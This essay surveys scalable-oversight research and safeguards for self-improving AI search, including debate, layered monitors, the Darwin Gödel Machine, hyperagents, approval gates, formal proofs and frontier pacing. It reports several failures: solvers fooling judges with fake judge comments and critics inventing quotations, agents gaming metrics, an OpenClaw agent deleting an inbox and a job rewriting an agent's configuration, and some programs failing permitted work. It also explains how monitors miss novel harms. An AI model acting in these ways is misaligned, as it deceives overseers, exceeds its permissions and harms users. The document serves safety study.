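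Very weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and a judge then assesses the result. This method beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but it was about three points worse than debate for stronger judges.

### Training against an AI judge

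Overoptimisation can undermine an AI judge just as it does a reward model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the fraction of votes in favour was the solver's reward, r. In the debate version, the model being trained also played the critic, whose reward was 1 − r. If the judge accepted a solution in six of its eight votes, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

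Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. For example, it inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge, and it did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy didn't collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic recovered 45% of the gap, by the same measure as for weak-to-strong training.

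However, when critiques had no length limit, critics quickly learned to win by writing long ones, and the researchers had to cap them at 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. When they weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made up for some of this.

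Other remedies failed. Asking the solver to write its solution in numbered steps, which should have made the solution easier to check, led to lower accuracy than the ordinary method. Showing the judge two solutions to compare made the problem worse, although paired comparisons had helped Rosu and Wang train their auditor.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found the same pattern of rising approval without better answers in much smaller models. In one case, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges were fooled less, but Wang couldn't establish whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the system determined how quickly judges were fooled. This matters for open-ended search because, if the judge's own ability determines the pace, a good judge might remain useful for a while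 after the system overtakes it.

### What open-ended search changes

In all these experiments, the overseer had a definite question to answer, such as whether a solution was correct or which of two statements was true. An open-ended search has no final task to divide into parts, and it may produce artifacts for which nobody has yet thought of the right question. The court assistant could check a list of requirements because legislators had written them, but nobody has a similar list for a new kind of learning algorithm.

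People can still ask some questions about every artifact, such as whether a program could send data over the internet. Two models could debate that question even for a program unlike any seen before. Debate should work for harms that people have thought of, but it is less useful for deciding which research directions are worthwhile or predicting what an unfamiliar agent might do.

The search also moves away from the examples the overseer learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model to classify ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, a strong model trained on these labels did worse than the weak model. They got better results by training several weak models and letting the strong model learn which to rely on. Every photograph still belonged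 to one of the original categories, but an open-ended search can create things that belong to none of them.

Similar problems arise as tasks get harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports that AI judges tend to miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. An overseer that never improved would therefore miss more shortcuts as the search moved on to harder problems.

The amount of reading is also a problem. A debate in the format Carro and colleagues used can run to 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. At that length, reading one debate for each of a million artifacts would take a person about 20 years of full-time work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They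 quote an OpenAI researcher who says there is "no choice" but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what the first copy produces.

Bodkin and colleagues also say there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using formal scalable oversight methods in production. None of the experiments above placed an overseer inside a search that kept producing new kinds of artifacts. Sheth and colleagues propose such overseers but don't test them. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues is probably the closest test, because the critic and solver improved together, but the type of problem stayed the same.

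### Layers of monitors

Sheth and colleagues propose layered monitors to handle large volumes of output. A monitor that uses few resources passes only the worrying cases to a supervisor that uses more. Suppose a search produces a million programs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful programs and 1% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 10,090 for people to review. At ten seconds each, this takes 28 hours. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful programs they see, they will catch 81. A random sample of the same size would contain only about one harmful program.

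But this advantage lasts only while the monitor can recognise harm. If the search finds a new kind of harmful program that the monitor flags no more often than harmless ones, reviewers will again see about one in 100 of them. They will have no warning, because the number of flagged programs will be about what they expect from false alarms.

A more expensive supervisor may share the cheap monitor's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a cheap judge with panels of larger language models. In 83 cases where the cheap judge was confident but wrong, the median verdict of three larger models was the same wrong answer 82 times. A monitor that escalates only uncertain cases would not have passed these on, and escalating them to this panel would have corrected at most one. Some of the errors could be in the reference answers, but the overlap is still large.

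Adding more AI judges also helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Averaging three judges instead of using one reduces the variance of the error by two-thirds if their mistakes are independent, but by only 13% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.8.

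Judges are more useful when they differ from one another. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64% when the members were different AI models with different personas, but it did not improve panels made up of copies of one model. This is a reason to keep people in the upper layers even when they are less capable than the models, provided they make different mistakes.

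### Overseers that evolve, and who checks them

Sheth and colleagues also propose overseers that evolve alongside the system to keep up with it. These overseers would learn to assess new kinds of artifacts and adjust how much uncertainty they tolerate as the search progresses. Similar systems could simulate where the search might go next, so that people could step in before a harmful artifact appeared.

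In preliminary debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Overseers may therefore need to learn from the system they oversee. But the critic and solver both seem to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, rather than continually pushing each other to improve.

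One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for persuading the judge to reject them. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. An evolving safety overseer rewarded for finding problems might similarly raise false alarms. If people selected overseers whose reports they found convincing, they would be training the overseers on human preferences, with the same weaknesses as other preference-based training.

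Somebody would therefore have to check the overseer, and if that were another AI, somebody would have to check it too. This regress is harmless if each level is easier to judge than the one below, because people can eventually take over. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this idea with critiques of critiques. On Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics, an AI model was right 46% of the time, people who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued the AI's own critiques were right 56% of the time. On an English exam with a larger model, people took an average of 22 minutes to answer the questions and 15 minutes to critique critiques.

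These results suggest that checking can get slightly easier at higher levels, but people were still wrong on 44% of the mathematics questions. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether the extra level had helped. A new research direction or an agent's motives would have no known answer to compare against, and a higher level could be more convincing without being more accurate.

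An open-ended search also raises the question of how often the overseer needs replacing. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this kind of repeated risk. If each replacement has a probability p of failing in a way that permanently loses control, the number of replacements after which the chance of keeping control falls to one half is

log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If each replacement of the overseer has an independent 5% chance of failure, people would more likely than not have lost control after 14 replacements. An open-ended search keeps needing new overseers, so the chance of keeping control eventually approaches zero unless the risk of each replacement falls quickly enough. A team could avoid this by stopping the search before it outgrows an overseer that people have already tested.

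## Approval gates, independent checks and the power to stop

A team can stop a search before people can no longer oversee it, without having to decide which artifacts are good. The same is true of running the search in an isolated environment, requiring approval before certain steps, limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last, and proving that a program has a particular property. These safeguards become preference-based training only if somebody feeds the results back into the search. Each still depends on human knowledge, but usually of something narrower than whether an artifact is worth having. Researchers have tried several of these safeguards on systems that rewrite their own code.

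### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on its language model's training. The system they designed tests each change instead.

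It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program that gives the model tools and organises its work. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds the feature to its code to make a new agent.
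3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had started attempting a task several times and using a language model to choose the best attempt. The changes also helped a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original program and 59.5% with the evolved one.

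Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. An approval gate that let through only improvements would have rejected them and ended the lineage that produced the best agent.

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with strict time limits and limited network access. Agents could rewrite themselves but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, kept a full history so they could undo changes, and did not use the agents for real work. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, although an agent gamed its metric.

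None of the four steps requires a person's approval, but one of them could include it. The SWE-bench run produced fewer than six agents a day over about two weeks, so a small team could have read every change before the search built on it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future systems could also include a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### Hyperagents

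In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turns an agent's test results into instructions for improving it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself.

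The researchers wanted a method that would work outside coding. Getting better at coding should also make an agent better at rewriting its own code, but getting better at poetry may not.

On the task of reviewing conference papers, the hyperagents' median accuracy over five runs rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing human-designed reviewer program. The 0% is misleading because the first agent simply did not give its answers in the required format. On a second task, writing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved with a standard reward.

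The hyperagents also got better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents from these runs and gave them the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, while the original meta agent typically made no progress in the same number of rounds. Transferring the meta agent without its task agent worked almost as well, at 62%. Some meta agents had written code to track performance across versions and had started keeping notes on which changes worked. One noted that a recent version was accepting 94% of papers and had "over-corrected".

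Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say these results don't establish that such improvement can accelerate by itself or continue without limit. They ran the programs in containers without general internet access, and they logged and published every prompt, output and code change. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents. This prevented direct leaks of the test, but the agents could still game the training score.

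In the main experiments, hyperagents couldn't change how the system chose parents or evaluated agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say this restriction improves safety and stability, but they also list it as a limitation and report early results from letting hyperagents change how parents are chosen. They therefore see the restriction as a safeguard that future systems might operate without.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them. Even complete logs are useful only if somebody has time to read them. The researchers also warn that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems become more capable. They suggest weighing the benefits of such systems against how much people are willing to trust them, rather than requiring absolute guarantees or full understanding, but they offer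 no test for when that trust would be justified.

### What isolation requires

Isolation is the least demanding of these safeguards, because people can use it to run a program even if nobody understands what the program does. They do have to find and close every route by which it could affect the outside world, including networks, shared files and other programs on the same computer. If they miss one, they may not find out until a program uses it.

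An isolated system can't do anything that requires access to the outside world. A team can test an email agent on an imitation inbox, but the agent isn't useful until it has access to a real one. People also take useful artifacts out of isolation. For instance, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published the mathematics grader that their hyperagents had improved. A grader is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the container offers no protection once people download what was inside it. Somebody would have to decide whether to release a more dangerous artifact.

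### Gates that use out-of-date tests

An approval gate requires a decision before an important step. The gate can be a person or a fixed set of tests, and tests are much faster. But *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can pass every test and later become unsafe without changing.

Researchers had language models repeatedly rewrite programs to run more efficiently. The programs had to check for permission before taking protected actions. A typical rewrite stored the result of the permission check and repeated the check only when the permission's version number changed. This worked until the researchers introduced delegated permissions, which somebody higher up could revoke without changing that number. The rewritten program then kept acting on revoked permissions, while the original remained correct because it checked every time.

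Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were unsafe under the new conditions. Programs from Qwen3 Coder remained correct, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by not completing permitted work. The researchers supplied new tests that revealed the problem, then compared four ways of using those tests across 72 runs, 24 for each language model.

| Tests for the program that the system rewrites next | Tests for the program that the system runs | Runs that ended with an unsafe program |
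|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 of 72 |
| New | Old | 22 of 72 |
| Old | New | 0 of 72 |
| New | New | 0 of 72 |

Retesting a program before rewriting it did not change what the system ran. Another 48 runs used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. In 22 of them, a system that relied on old scores kept choosing an unsafe program, even though the archive contained a correct one every time. After the researchers updated the scores, the new tests found no unsafe choices, but a separate set of tests still found three.

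Rejecting a program doesn't necessarily stop it. If the current program and all its proposed replacements fail their safety tests, a system may keep running the current one until something better arrives. In 14 cases where everything failed, keeping the current program never restored safety, but going back to the original always did. The original could also become unsafe after a different change, so it needs retesting too. If nothing in the archive passes, the system has to pause.

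Optimisation still brought benefits with these precautions in place. In the main study, the final programs under two of the safer rules were fully correct and cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

For a gate like this to work, somebody has to notice that the conditions have changed, write new tests, and decide beforehand what will run if everything fails. Noticing the change was easy here because the researchers made it themselves. An open-ended search can change the conditions itself, for example when one agent starts relying on another, and the tests may then be out of date without anyone realising.

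### Limits on how much each artifact may change

Sheth and colleagues propose a complexity budget, which is a cap on complexity or novelty. It is most useful when a reviewer already knows that the previous version was acceptable and can concentrate on the changes. If a 5,000-line program has a budget of 100 changed lines, the reviewer would have at most 100 lines to examine closely, plus whatever those lines affect.

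But small changes can add up. If a reviewer accepts any version that is at most 2% riskier than the one before, 80 versions could make the program nearly five times as risky (1.02⁸⁰ ≈ 4.9). A team could avoid this by also comparing each version with the last fully reviewed one.

The size of a change can also be a poor guide to its effect. Storing the result of a permission check may take only a few lines of code, but it made Zhang, Wang and colleagues' programs unsafe. A budget can give reviewers time to examine a change, but it doesn't show whether the change is safe.

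A well-understood early version is worth keeping even after the search has moved on, because it can be a better starting point for repairs. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models repair unsafe programs, the models restored safety more often by editing the original program than by editing the failed one, though the advantage varied between models.

### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof can cover every case within its assumptions, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. To verify a program formally, people state a property in a precise mathematical language, and a person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program has it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker works properly, people can trust the result even if they couldn't have found the proof themselves and can't follow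 it. Proof is therefore unusually well suited to supervising systems more capable than their overseers.

Writing such proofs can take experts years. Verifying the kernel, or core, of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first.

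A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing couldn't establish this for so many inputs. But the proof wouldn't cover larger inputs, and the program could still give wrong answers.

Somebody must therefore choose the right property to prove, which requires knowing the program's purpose and surroundings. Suppose a team had proved that one of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' programs always repeated its permission check when the version number changed. The proof would have remained valid after the researchers introduced delegated permissions, but the program would still have acted without permission. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, people need to read the statement with particular care, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong property.

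The Darwin Gödel Machine does not require proof that a change would be beneficial, but a search could still require proof of something much simpler, such as that each new program never writes outside a certain folder. It would reject any program that came without this proof. Unlike human review, this check would not become less reliable through fatigue. Honesty and good judgement are much harder to define in a form that a proof checker can use, so proof offers little help with an agent's motives.

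### Two failures with OpenClaw

Outside the laboratory, people often give agents access to real accounts and rely on being able to intervene. Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw agents in which this went wrong.

In one incident, a user told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on the user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, a process that compresses older material discarded this instruction. The agent carried on with its task and began deleting the inbox. The user noticed but couldn't stop it remotely.

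The approval gate in this case existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory. A gate is more reliable if it is outside the agent, for example if the email service blocks deletions until a person confirms them. A stop button is also more reliable outside the agent. To use one, people need to know that something is going wrong while there is still time to act, and they need to be able to cut off the agent from wherever they are. If the agent had deleted one message a second, a user who took five minutes to reach the right computer would have lost 300 messages.

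The other incident, in which a nightly job edited an agent's own configuration file, took longer to discover. A stop button would not have helped for the first two weeks because nobody knew there was a problem. By then the job could have run 14 times, and stopping it would not have removed the instructions it had already added. The user would also have needed an earlier copy of the file and some idea of which version was still good. An alert whenever the file changed would probably have revealed the problem on the first night.

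Some users have since made this kind of change easier. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw's add-ons now include "Self-Evolve" skills, which let agents modify their own configurations, prompts and memory without asking for confirmation.

### How oversight wears people out

Even when the approval gate is outside the agent, someone has to pay attention to it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

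Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a person answers 50 a day. They will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days. On the other 19 days, approving every request without reading it would give the same result as reading each one.

Skills also decline without practice. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. They also cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who made that second assumption would have accepted Zhang, Wang and colleagues' programs.

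Developers may then use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent, and careless approvals would count as evidence of what people want. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop in which poor oversight produces agents that are harder to oversee.

Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from older kinds of automation or from people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. It doesn't show how quickly someone supervising an open-ended search would lose concentration or skill. But the general problem is well established in other fields, and it would have plenty of time to develop during a search that runs for months.

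Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments and build interfaces that help people catch up on what an agent has done. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their skills in use. These measures take up some of the time that people hoped to save by using agents. A team could also measure attention directly by planting a few harmful requests and counting how many its reviewers catch.

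Asking people to approve fewer steps would also help. If an agent works in a sandbox, most of its steps can't do damage outside it, so people need to approve only the few that reach outside the sandbox or can't be undone. A tired person can still decide whether an agent may delete 4,000 emails. Deciding whether a search should build on an unfamiliar learning algorithm is much harder, and an approval gate doesn't make it easier. AI-assisted review may help with such decisions, within the limits of the assistant's abilities.

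### What companies automating AI research do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI. Its agents can run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The company says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

Outsiders have had some opportunity to check how close it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's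 contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The check was still independent, since people outside the company saw the evidence. But everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

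In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should limit how fast capabilities improve so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's.

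As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and that the company may lengthen the wait later. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

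The waiting period is an approval gate that opens automatically. The rule takes effect without anyone judging the new model, so bad judgement can't make it fail, but it achieves little unless people use the time to examine the model. People took the same length of time, two weeks, to notice that an OpenClaw agent was editing its own instructions. The rule covers only the newest model, so older ones can continue the same research during the wait. People also have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, which could be difficult when a method makes a model both safer and more useful.

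Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would add 12 to 18 months.

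OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a complexity budget for whole models. Companies would agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with similar data from his company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but points out that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A model could therefore change in important ways while staying within the budget, which is also a problem with limits on lines of code.

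Pachocki's proposal has an advantage over a fixed waiting period, because the gate would stay closed until people had caught up. Somebody would still have to define the milestone and decide whether a company had reached it.

Amodei opposes a complete stop, arguing that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits. Amodei also believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one.

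Much of this disagreement is about how long people need to learn to oversee such systems. A series of short delays could be enough if they need months, but if they need many years, no company is likely to wait that long while its competitors continue. Anthropic itself currently decides how long its waiting period lasts and when its safety work is good enough to resume training.
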